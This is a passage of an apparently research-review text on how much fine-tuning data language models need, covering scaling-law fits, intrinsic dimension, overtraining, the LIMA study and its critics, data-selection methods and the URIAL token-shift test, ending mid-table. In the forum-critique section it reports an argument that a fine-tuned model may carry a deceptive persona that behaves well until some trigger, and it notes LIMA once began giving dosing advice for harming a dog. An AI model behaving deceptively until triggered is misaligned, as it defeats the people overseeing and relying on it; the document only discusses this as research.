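$$L = A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D_f^{-\beta} + E$$

The two formulas disagree about small datasets. In the multiplied version, doubling the model saves the same factor of examples whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a million. In the added version, suppose a model of size $N_1$ with $D_1$ examples has the same loss as a larger model of size $N_2$ with $D_2$ examples. Then

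$$B\,D_2^{-\beta} = B\,D_1^{-\beta} + A\,(N_1^{-\alpha} - N_2^{-\alpha})$$

When examples are very scarce, $B\,D_1^{-\beta}$ is so large that model size barely changes the total. The larger model is still better, but it needs almost as many examples as the small one to reach a given score ($D_2 \approx D_1$). When examples are plentiful, the saving becomes very large, because no amount of data lets the small model match the larger one.

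For full fine-tuning, the multiplied formula predicted held-out results more accurately than the added formula, with less than half the error on both translation tasks. For LoRA, the two were about equally accurate, though the added formula did better on summarisation (an error of 0.017 against 0.022). All the full fine-tuning runs used at least 100,000 examples, so the multiplied formula is well supported where data is plentiful but has little support at around a thousand examples, where people most want to use it.

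### When examples can replace parameters

The best evidence here for smaller datasets is the T5 study by Kirstain and colleagues, in which a model about four times smaller needed about four times as many examples to match the larger one. The full fine-tuning exponents from Zhang and colleagues would give a factor between 25 and 98. The comparison is loose, because the tasks and models differ and Kirstain and colleagues measured accuracy instead of loss. Still, the added formula would also predict a much smaller saving at a few hundred examples.

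Kirstain and colleagues trained 7,680 models. For each task, they fitted a linear regression in which each increase in model size and each fourfold increase in examples counted as one step. They then calculated the share of the improvement that came from size. For most tasks this share was between 0.4 and 0.7, so size and examples both mattered. For questions that the model had to answer from memory, it was 0.9 or higher.

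Their explanation concerns what a model can learn from one example and apply to another. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Micronesia. If the options are Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir, a model that has never connected Palikir with Micronesia can rule out Rome and Tokyo, which are well-known capitals of other countries, and guess between the other two. It can learn to eliminate options this way from a few hundred questions on any subject. Without the options, it has to know the answer, and training on questions about other countries won't help.

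The researchers tested one set of questions with and without candidate answers. They also removed the answer options from three multiple-choice datasets, and again the benefit of extra examples mostly vanished. They traced the slight improvement that remained in the first set to the 11.7% of test answers that also appeared in the largest training sets. In translation and summarisation, the input contains the content the model needs, so the explanation correctly implies that examples should help with both.

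Some of the main comparisons in this study don't isolate the effect of model size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the 800-million-parameter T5 scored 65.0 after 32 examples and 77.0 after 128, almost level with GPT-3's 77.5. Kirstain and colleagues conclude that 96 more examples helped as much as having 200 times more parameters. But T5 was fine-tuned on its examples, while GPT-3 only had examples in its prompt. Some of the difference comes from the method, and the comparison doesn't show how much.

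The full results also differ by task in a way that an average share hides. On PIQA, the model picks the more sensible of two ways to do a physical task, so guessing scores 50%. With 32 examples, the smallest model scored 55.2% and the largest, 40 times its size, scored 56.2%. With 2,048 examples, they scored 57.3% and 81.1%, so a large gain on this task required both a larger model and more examples. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the largest model was 32 points ahead with only 32 examples. Larger models did better on both tasks, but only the ARC-Easy result fits the claim that they need fewer examples to do well.

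### Fewer directions to search

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) offered a possible explanation for why larger models may need less data. They proposed that fine-tuning is a much smaller problem than the number of weights suggests, which would explain why a model with hundreds of millions of weights can be fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, even though there are far more unknowns than data.

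To measure its size, they froze the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and let training choose only a short list of $d$ numbers, $\theta^d$. A fixed random projection $P$ spread these numbers over all $D$ weights:

$$\theta^D = \theta_0^D + P(\theta^d)$$

With $d = 200$, training can move the model only along 200 randomly chosen directions. The researchers increased $d$ until the model reached 90% of its score with full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. The smallest $d$ that reaches the target is the intrinsic dimension, $d_{90}$.

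RoBERTa-Large, a model from Facebook, needed only 207 random directions to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, a task with about 3,700 training pairs. It needed 774 to judge whether two questions are duplicates, a task with about 363,000 pairs. Because the directions are random, the true minimum is probably lower. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret this number, the dimension, as a description length, which means that anyone who already has the pretrained model can store the solution to the sentence task in less than a kilobyte.

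They also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa model from scratch and measured $d_{90}$ every 10,000 steps on six tasks. It fell steadily throughout, although pretraining included none of the six tasks. Among eight published families of models, those with more parameters also generally had a lower intrinsic dimension. This is surprising, since one would expect a model with more weights to have more to adjust.

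If fine-tuning a larger model means setting fewer numbers, fewer examples should be enough to set them, which would explain why a larger model can make up for having less data. The trend is more convincing because the 90% target is relative to each model's own best score, so a stronger model has to reach a higher score. Larger models are usually stronger, so they probably reached a higher score with fewer dimensions.

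The evidence for size itself is weaker than the evidence for pretraining, though. Aghajanyan and colleagues say that the right experiment would train one recipe at many sizes, but that they lacked the resources to run it. They instead compared models that differed in much besides size. The recipe clearly matters, since on the duplicate-question task BERT-Base needed 8,030 dimensions and RoBERTa-Base, which is about as large, needed 896. The researchers also never varied the number of examples, so the idea that a model with a low intrinsic dimension needs less data remains a plausible inference.

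Zhang and colleagues did have models of many sizes trained with one recipe, but they measured loss, not intrinsic dimension. One of their side results is still consistent with a low intrinsic dimension. The loss barely changed when they raised the LoRA rank from 4 to 128, which gives 32 times as many trainable parameters, or when they lengthened the trained prompt. Even rank 4 gives the 1-billion-parameter model nearly 2 million trainable parameters. If a few thousand are enough, it makes sense that adding tens of millions didn't help.

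### Longer pretraining as an alternative to size

A developer with more computing power could pretrain a model of the same size on more text instead of enlarging it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their 1-billion-parameter models, using checkpoints saved at different points in pretraining. In all nine combinations of task and method, the exponent for pretraining data was smaller than the exponent for model size. For full fine-tuning on German the two were 0.21 and 0.52, so doubling the pretraining data cut the loss above the floor by about 14%, while doubling the model's size cut it by about 30%. Both changes double the computing needed for pretraining, so enlarging the model was the more effective use of it.

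The researchers acknowledge two limitations of this comparison. A checkpoint from the middle of a training run is a poor substitute for a model whose training was planned to end at that point. Translation and summarisation are also closed tasks, and for more creative writing a larger and more diverse corpus might matter more.

One reason longer pretraining can stop helping is that it shrinks only the term $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ in Barnett's formula and leaves the transfer gap $G$ unchanged. With his fitted coefficients, that term is about 0.05 for the made-up biographies at his model's last checkpoint, after 143,000 steps, while the gap is 2.57. Unlimited further pretraining on the same corpus would therefore remove only about 2% of the remaining reducible loss. For mathematics papers, the same calculation gives about 20%, but the true share could be much higher because his margin of error for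 that gap includes zero.

Barnett therefore advised developers to spend a limited budget mostly on pretraining when the gap is small and mostly on fine-tuning examples when it is large. He speculated, without testing it, that larger models have smaller gaps, which would also explain why model size helped more than pretraining data in the Google experiments.

More pretraining can also lower the loss on a task without improving performance on it. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained T5 models with 3 billion parameters on English, German, French or Romanian text, alone or in mixtures. They then fine-tuned checkpoints on translation from English and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference.

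When the pretraining data was split equally between the two languages being translated, BLEU and loss both improved steadily with more pretraining. When it was only English, loss on translation into French still fell smoothly, but past a certain amount of pretraining BLEU levelled off erratically and sometimes fell. This happened with fine-tuning sets of 42 million and 210 million tokens. With the full 21 billion tokens, models with no pretraining did about as well as pretrained ones.

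Isik and colleagues attribute the stalling to poor alignment between the pretraining data and the task. They score alignment by how much of the data is in the two languages involved, but the score doesn't predict where stalling occurs. Pretraining on French or Romanian alone scores zero for English-to-German translation, yet BLEU still rose smoothly. Poor alignment seems necessary for stalling but not sufficient, so something else about English-to-French must trigger it.

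A larger model may likewise need fewer examples to reach a given loss, but the saving may be smaller or absent when measured by output quality, as the BLEURT scores for German suggested.

### Overtrained models

All of these studies assume that more pretraining at worst stops helping. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports cases where it does harm, and the small-model ossification in the Python experiments was an early sign of something similar. Springer, Goyal and colleagues used open models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They fine-tuned these checkpoints to follow instructions, tuning the learning rate for each one, and tested them on instruction following and ten general benchmarks.

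The base model OLMo-1B, with about a billion parameters, kept improving through its last checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens. Surprisingly, after fine-tuning on a set of conversations from Anthropic, that checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% lower on ARC, a science benchmark. Overall it did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, which is a strong name for a loss of 2% or 3%.

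They propose that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to any change. To test this, they pretrained small models with 15 to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer the model had trained. The gains from pretraining exceeded this growing damage at first but not later, so the noisy model's performance improved and then declined. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. The experiment also addressed a flaw in the OLMo comparison, whose checkpoints came from one run and so differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of pretraining.

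A simple mathematical model suggests why sensitivity might grow. Springer and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Let $\sigma_n$ be the strength of the $n$th pattern, $d$ the width of the network and $\gamma$ the size of the noise added to its weights. Compared with stopping one pattern earlier, learning the $n$th pattern changes the noisy network's pretraining loss by at least

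$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Learning the pattern removes $\sigma_n^2$ of error, but the noise then disturbs the new pattern and adds at least $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. Learning strong patterns is therefore worthwhile, but once $\sigma_n$ falls below $2d\gamma^2$, each further pattern makes the noisy network worse. Late in pretraining, a network is learning weak patterns, which would be the most fragile. Real language models aren't linear, so this shows only that the effect can arise in a simple setting.

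Lower learning rates reduce the damage but can also stop the model from learning the new task. When Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best on each new task, the small models with the most pretraining did worse on the new task in only two of six cases. In four of the six, including mathematics and code, they did worse on the general web text used in pretraining. Much of the harm is therefore forgetting, which isn't evidence that overtrained models need more examples to learn a task. The researchers didn't vary the number of examples.

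Overtraining also seems to depend on model size. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed none at up to 3 trillion tokens. One possible explanation is the number of tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B showed overtraining beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or more than 2,000 per parameter, while 3 trillion tokens give the 7-billion-parameter model only about 430. If this ratio determines when overtraining begins, the larger model would show it only after much more pretraining. But larger models may instead be more robust, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and colleagues pretrained their 1-billion-parameter models on fewer than 300 tokens per parameter, so the steady gains they found from pretraining don't conflict with this result. Meta pretrained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, which is close enough to OLMo-1B's ratio that the question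 matters in practice.

Later work partly supports the finding. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tested how stable fine-tuning is, meaning whether two slightly different runs end up at similar solutions. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable for small vision models, but only inconsistently for BERT-type language models, and it could make fine-tuning less stable for larger models that generate text. The BERT models had gone through their pretraining data about 100 times, far more than is usual for large models now, so their results may reflect overfitting.

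Other researchers question whether the problem lies in the pretrained model. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) raises the possibility that a model of fixed size can't fit both its pretraining data and its fine-tuning data, but investigates the optimisation process instead. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a direct test on OLMo-1B. Ordinary fine-tuning switches abruptly from web text to instructions. The researchers instead shifted the training objective gradually from one to the other, or kept mixing in some pretraining text throughout. Both methods reduced the damage from overtraining. With gradual shifting, the best result on one of the two instruction datasets came from the final checkpoint, which should have been the most overtrained. This suggests that the last 700 billion tokens of pretraining had taught the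 model something useful, and that the abrupt switch in fine-tuning was destroying it.

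## LIMA: a chat assistant from 1,000 examples

In the translation experiments, models were still improving after millions of examples. But in May 2023, Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reported a model for general conversation that was fine-tuned on only 1,000 prompts and answers. They called it LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment". They started from LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, and used no reinforcement learning. People often liked LIMA's answers at least as much as those of commercial assistants.

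### Where the 1,000 examples came from

The researchers wanted questions that varied as much as possible and answers that all had the style of a helpful AI assistant. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of 179 question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing. They wrote another 200 themselves. The last 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, such as summarising and paraphrasing, with one example picked at random from each of 50 tasks.

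LIMA sampled Stack Exchange so that the biggest sites wouldn't dominate. It took highly rated questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. A filter then removed answers that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. For each wikiHow example, LIMA picked one of 19 categories and then an article from it. It chose the Reddit stories and poems by hand, because popular answers there tend to be jokes.

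The researchers often acknowledged the question before answering it in the responses they wrote themselves, because early tests suggested that this consistent format helped. For the thirteen prompts that were toxic or malicious, they wrote replies that refused at least part of the request and explained why.

The whole set came to about 750,000 tokens, nearly half of them from wikiHow's long articles. Assembling this small amount of text took a lot of human judgement, on top of the votes of each site's users. The researchers list this effort, which is hard to scale up, as the main limitation of their approach.

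### Training by hand

Training ran for up to 15 passes through the data in batches of 32 examples, or about 470 weight updates. Perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose during training, which normally means that a model is memorising its training set. But the grades ChatGPT gave the model's answers also rose.

LIMA therefore chose a version of the model by hand from between the 5th and 10th passes over the training data, using 50 development prompts. A scaling law that predicts loss would have led to the wrong choice.

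### What the ties do to the human study

The test set had 300 prompts, 230 from a second group of the paper's authors and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers saw two answers to each prompt and marked one as significantly better, or neither. The competitors were Alpaca 65B, OpenAI's DaVinci003 and GPT-4, Google's Bard, and Anthropic's Claude, as they stood in April 2023. Alpaca 65B was the same LLaMA model as LIMA, but fine-tuned on 52,000 examples whose answers DaVinci003 had generated.

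The paper's abstract says that LIMA's answers were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 46% against Claude, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003. These percentages count every tie as a success for LIMA, and a tie means only that the worker saw no significant difference. Counting ties in the competitor's favour instead gives very different numbers:

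| Competitor | LIMA better | Neither | Competitor better | LIMA equal or better | Competitor equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 47% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 56% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 67% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 82% |

A post on an AI safety forum, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, estimates what would happen if workers had to choose. It treats the strength of a worker's preference as normally distributed, with a tie whenever the preference falls inside a narrow band around zero. If LIMA wins a share $a$ of comparisons and loses a share $b$, its share without ties is

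$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)+\Phi^{-1}(1-b)}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a given point. For GPT-4, $a$ is 0.18 and $b$ is 0.57, which gives LIMA 29%. By the same method LIMA gets 34% against Claude, 45% against Bard, 54% against DaVinci003 and 64% against Alpaca. Dropping the ties altogether would be harsher on LIMA in the GPT-4 comparison, leaving it with 24%.

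LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 could also be due to chance. With one vote per prompt, 44% to 35% is 132 wins to 105, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

Only the Alpaca comparison holds the pretrained model fixed. GPT-4, Claude and Bard differed from LIMA in both pretraining and post-training, so a win or loss against them can't be attributed to either one alone. LIMA clearly beat Alpaca with 1/52 of the examples, but the two training sets differed in quality as well as size. The result shows that 1,000 carefully prepared examples can beat 52,000 mediocre ones. It doesn't show whether 52,000 carefully prepared examples would have done better still.

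The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them to another model's. Of these, 25 were excellent and six failed to meet the prompt's requirements. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, 45% of the answers were excellent and 20% failed, so the model was not just repeating formats it had seen, though 20 is a small sample.

### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on different training sets. They sampled five answers to each test prompt and had ChatGPT grade them for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

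To test the effect of diversity, LIMA compared training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 from wikiHow, where the answers are good but every question asks how to do something. Stack Exchange did significantly better, although the two sites also differ in other ways, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. To test quality, LIMA compared the filtered Stack Exchange examples with unfiltered ones, and filtering raised the grades by half a point. Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples in steps, up to 16 times the starting amount, did not improve the grades.

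The flat line is the paper's best evidence for the corollary, since the experiment varied only the amount of data. Its scope is narrow, though, because the extra examples all came from one source and the only measure was one chatbot's ratings of helpfulness, which may not reflect improvements in, say, the accuracy of calculations.

According to a footnote, the 7-billion-parameter model could be tuned with 1,000 examples, but using at least 2,000 improved stability. The paper gives no measurements for this, and the improvement may come from the batch size, not from a greater need for data in smaller models. For smaller models the researchers used batches of 64 examples instead of 32, so with 1,000 examples the 7-billion-parameter model got half as many updates per pass as LIMA did. Doubling the examples restores the number of updates. Even if the smaller model did need twice as much data,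 that wouldn't confirm the fitted exponents for translation, which would predict a difference of hundreds or thousands of times between models of these sizes.

### Thirty dialogues and thirteen refusals

None of the 1,000 examples was a conversation with more than one exchange. LIMA could still hold one and refer back to earlier turns, but in 6 of 10 test conversations it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. The researchers added 30 dialogues, 10 they wrote themselves and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads, and fine-tuned LLaMA again from the start. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 of 42 turns to 1 of 46.

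Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so this result is probably the paper's most persuasive evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Structured documents gave a similar result. Early versions of LIMA struggled to write a text with several specified parts. After training with six more examples of such formats, the model could write a marketing plan with the requested headings, though its fine-tuning data contained no marketing plans.

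LIMA's training set included 13 examples of refusal. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when the intent was implicit. When asked for something to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and began to give dosing guidelines. The paper describes LIMA as less robust than a commercial product, since an adversarial prompt or unlucky sampling can produce a weak answer.

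### The forum critique and its replies

The forum post calls the paper "straightforwardly misleading". Besides the ties, it mainly complains that the researchers ran no standard benchmarks, such as tests of general knowledge or common falsehoods. It also objects that they tested the 30 safety prompts only on LIMA. Most of the test prompts came from the researchers themselves, and failing to get unsafe answers from your own model proves little unless you know how often the same prompts get them from other models. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback largely to make a model safe and consistent, so a preference vote on ordinary prompts leaves out much of what the method is meant to improve.

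Some commenters thought this overstated. One pointed out that general-knowledge tests measure capability, which alignment training is unlikely to improve, and the author agreed that they were only examples of using a standard test where one exists. Another argued that human evaluation is usually better than benchmarks, because benchmark questions may be badly designed or may have leaked into the training data. The same commenter added that GPT-4 is a much harder comparison for LIMA than a model built with similar resources.

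The post also argues from theory that fine-tuning on a small set of good examples can't rule out deceptive behavior. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, including harmful and deceptive ones. A deceptive writer might behave well until some trigger, so the good examples are consistent with that writer too. One commenter replied that eliminating bad answers was never part of the hypothesis. The author then applied the argument to the corollary instead, that a rather small set of examples is enough to "sufficiently" tune a model, and said that if the corollary is false, so is the hypothesis. But he conceded that nobody had defined "sufficiently", and that answering safely 80% of the time might count.

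That last step is weaker than it sounds, because a model might need a great many examples to use the right format reliably on every kind of prompt, even if it learns no new knowledge from them. The corollary would then be false, but the main claim about knowledge would still hold. The argument matters for safety, where, as another commenter noted, answering 99.7% of prompts well could be a terrible record.

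Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) supplied some of the missing benchmarks in *Long Is More for Alignment*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on LIMA's examples and ran part of a standard suite of reasoning and knowledge tests. The average score rose from 53.1% for the base model to 55.9%. They could not use HellaSwag, one of the tests the forum post recommended, because LIMA's training set contains some of its questions, and they left out a mathematics test because every model scored so badly. They assume that all the models learned the same facts in pretraining, so they attribute the gain to better task-following. They also cite an earlier study of other base models, by Jha and colleagues. On tasks that were not judged by a chatbot, that study found that models trained on LIMA's examples did worse than models trained on Alpaca's 52,000.

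### The longest answers

Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether LIMA's careful curation was necessary. They selected the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from Alpaca's 52,000, using no other criterion. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on these examples and, separately, on LIMA's. With GPT-4 as judge, the model trained on the long examples was preferred in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained on LIMA's in 28.3%. GPT-3.5 had rated most of the long examples only 3.5 out of 5 for quality.

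Chatbot judges tend to favour long answers, so the researchers forced the models trained on other Alpaca sets to write longer ones. The judges still preferred the model trained on long examples. That model also won 71% of 425 human votes against a model trained on all of Alpaca, with voters told to ignore length.

The advantage over LIMA's examples did not hold everywhere. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and these are some of the win rates:

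| Base model | All 52,000 Alpaca examples | LIMA's 1,000 | Longest 1,000 | Longest 1,000, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.74% | 2.74% | 3.16% | 6.00% |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.90% | 5.64% | 4.80% | 8.44% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.42% | 6.76% | 7.13% | 11.74% |

For the last column, GPT-3.5 criticised each long answer and wrote a better version. Adding random noise to the inputs during training raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama's score to 7.88%. The same base model trained on 326,000 examples and 64,000 preference pairs scored 8.20%, so in this test 1,000 good examples worked nearly as well as the much larger training set.

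The table also shows that the value of LIMA's examples depends heavily on the base model. They were worth about twice as much on the 13-billion-parameter Llama as on the 7-billion one, and more still on Mistral, which has only 7 billion parameters but was pretrained better. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the differences. The comparison also can't show that a larger model needs fewer examples, because every model was fine-tuned on the same 1,000.

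### Automatic selection and the random baseline

LIMA helped to start a search for automatic ways to pick small, good sets, and random selection has proved surprisingly hard to beat. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested nine approaches on much larger pools than earlier work had used. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and averaged its scores on seven tests, from mathematics and code to chat. The table gives four of the methods:

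| Method | 10,000 chosen from 200,000 | 10,000 chosen from 5.8 million | 326,000 chosen from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Highest perplexity selects the examples that the base model predicts worst. IFD compares the loss on an answer given its question with the loss on the answer alone, and favours examples where the question helps least in predicting the answer. Both methods did worse than random selection, and got worse when they had more data to choose from. RDS+ starts from a few dozen or a few hundred sample questions of the kind the model will face. It represents each candidate by the model's internal activations and picks the candidates most similar to the samples.

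In the 10,000-example experiments, RDS+ chose a separate training set for each test. Together, the seven specialised models did about as well as one general model trained on 326,000 examples, which came within 0.1 points of a model trained on all 5.8 million. So a small set can work well when developers know exactly what they want the model to do. For a general assistant without targeted selection, performance had clearly not levelled off at 10,000 examples, since increasing a randomly chosen set to 326,000 raised the average score by 6.4 points and the chat score from 29.0 to 43.2.

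Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, looked for the reason that choosing hard examples does so badly. They scored examples with five measures of difficulty, on three sets of multiple-choice questions and two base models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and again random choice was often as good or better. They suspected that hard examples cluster in a few corners of the data. To measure this, they sorted all the examples into clusters by the model's internal representation of them. They then compared the distribution over clusters in the full set, $P$, with the distribution in the chosen subset, $Q$:

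$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, so a JSD of zero means that the subset has the same mix as the whole. Random subsets always had the lowest JSD. Across methods, the correlation between JSD and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so subsets with poorer coverage tended to do worse. This doesn't prove that coverage was the cause, because the hardest examples may also include more mislabelled ones.

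Pandia and colleagues then selected for coverage directly. They divided the data into as many clusters as the number of examples they wanted and took one example from each. On the three question sets, this only matched random choice, as expected if random choice already covers them well. On the Tülu 3 training mixture, which combines many kinds of data unevenly, it beat every other method when the subset was small. This agrees with LIMA's ablation, where varied questions beat uniform ones.

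Other results are more favourable to careful selection. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), random subsets of 1% to 15% of Alpaca always did worse than the full set, while subsets chosen by the paper's method did better. Alpaca contains many poor answers, and a random subset keeps the same proportion of them. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that selected subsets of 10% beat the full data in nearly every evaluation. However, the gains over other selection methods can be small. With 10,000 examples, the method in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) beat the best alternative by 1% to 3% on models that were already instruction-tuned.

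### How much data developers use now

The idea that 1,000 examples can be enough is still in circulation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a section on data quality called "The LIMA Principle". But the technical reports in which developers describe their own models show supervised fine-tuning on a completely different scale:

- Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe an open recipe from Amazon for a model with 106 billion parameters. It uses 9.01 million examples and 44.5 billion tokens, about 60,000 times as much text as LIMA.
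- *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three passes of 40 billion tokens each, mostly of a model writing and testing code.
- *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives about 12.5 million rows of data for the first of its fine-tuning phases.
- *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives about 3.16 million examples and 1.83 billion tokens for a model small enough to run on a phone, with 0.3 billion parameters.

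Smaller fine-tuning sets are still used for narrower tasks. *TUDUM* (2026) used 15,991 examples, mostly mathematics, to train an existing 27-billion-parameter model to reason in Turkish.

We can't tell from these figures whether larger models need less data. The model with 106 billion parameters got almost three times as many examples as the one with 0.3 billion, but developers use the data they have and can afford, and none of these totals was measured as the minimum a model needs. Fine-tuning sets have also grown because assistants now do more. In the Amazon recipe, mathematics and coding agents make up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the tokens the model learns to produce, because each example contains long reasoning or many steps of work.

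Chang and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up", which sounds like a rejection of the superficial alignment hypothesis, but they also say that it "elicits much of the model's capability", which sounds like an endorsement. After supervised fine-tuning, their model scored 90.8 on a 2025 mathematics competition and 68.2 on difficult science questions, against 84.2 and 73.9 for the finished assistant released by the base model's developer. These results don't show which description is right, because they don't report how the base model did on either test before fine-tuning, or how a smaller training set would have done. Much of their data consists of reasoning and solutions written by other strong models, so the model had plenty of opportunity to learn more than a format from the nine million examples.

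## Assistant behaviour from prompts and small changes to the output

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared tuned models with their base versions, token by token, to find which parts of an assistant's behaviour came from fine-tuning. These parts can't be identified from the finished assistant's test scores. If the two versions differ only in a few words of phrasing, a base model should need very little help to behave like an assistant. Researchers have since tried several kinds of help, from three examples in a prompt to a retrained output layer.

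### The token-shift test

The test starts with a tuned model's answer to a question, generated by always taking the most probable next token. At each position in the answer, the researchers give the base model the question and the answer up to that point, then check how the base model ranks the token that the tuned model chose next. They call the position unshifted if the base model ranks that token first, marginal if it ranks it second or third, and shifted if it ranks it lower.

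Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted between Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The shifted share was similarly low for two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models.

Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic. Some opened an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello"), some introduced a list ("Here", "1") and some belonged to warnings and refusals ("However", "sorry", "cannot"). Tokens that stated facts were mostly unshifted, such as the word "Chihuahua" and the figures for weight and length in an answer about a dog breed. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment tuning mainly teaches a model the language style of an assistant, and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

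### Agreement after someone else's opening

The weakness of this inference is that at every position the base model continues text that the tuned model has already started well, so it never has to write an answer of its own.

Suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number. On its own, the base model writes "Yes, 91 is prime." The tuned model writes "Let's test small factors. 91 divided by 7 is 13, so 91 is not prime." Suppose also that, in the token-shift test, the base model's top choice differs from the tuned model's answer only at the opening "Let's" and matches every later token, including the 7 and the 13. Only one token in about 25 has shifted, so the base model agrees with 96% of the tuned model's answer, even though its own answer was wrong.

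This example supports the hypothesis, because the base model could do the division and only needed a push towards working it out. But suppose the tuned model had instead written that 91 is 100 minus 9, which is (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), and the base model's prediction differed only at "100". The percentage of shifted tokens would be the same, but the one shifted token would contain the idea that solves the problem, and the rest would be routine algebra. The kind of token that shifts is therefore better evidence in the study than the percentage.

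The same study shows how much a small percentage can matter. The chat model's answers averaged about 247 words. Even at one token per word, that means the base model's first choice was a different token at about 55 positions per answer, and at about 19 of these the chat model's token wasn't in the base model's top three. When the base model answered with only a simple question-and-answer layout to guide it, GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated its answers 2.90 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.47 for the chat model's.

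Some features of the test exaggerate the effect of tuning. The chat model got its official prompt, which includes instructions to be helpful and avoid harmful content, while the base model got only the plain layout. Some of the shifted warnings may therefore come from those instructions. A change of rank can also be trivial. In an answer about the creators of Superman, the chat model continued "two American comic book" with "artists" but gave "writers" almost the same probability. The base model preferred "writers" and ranked "artists" third.

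### Three examples and no training

If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt that demonstrates the style might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with a method called URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment"). The prompt is about 1,000 tokens long and contains general instructions for a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three questions with model answers. The questions ask for types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. Most of the effort went into writing the answers, which greet the user, use numbered points where helpful and close in a friendly tone. The answer about torture declines and suggests calmer ways to deal with the theft.

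Every question gets the same three examples, and the model's weights don't change. This is a form of in-context learning. The researchers tested it on 1,000 instructions, 200 of them designed to provoke harmful answers, and had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score the results on six qualities, such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. These are the averages:

| Base model | Question only | URIAL | Official tuned version |
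|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
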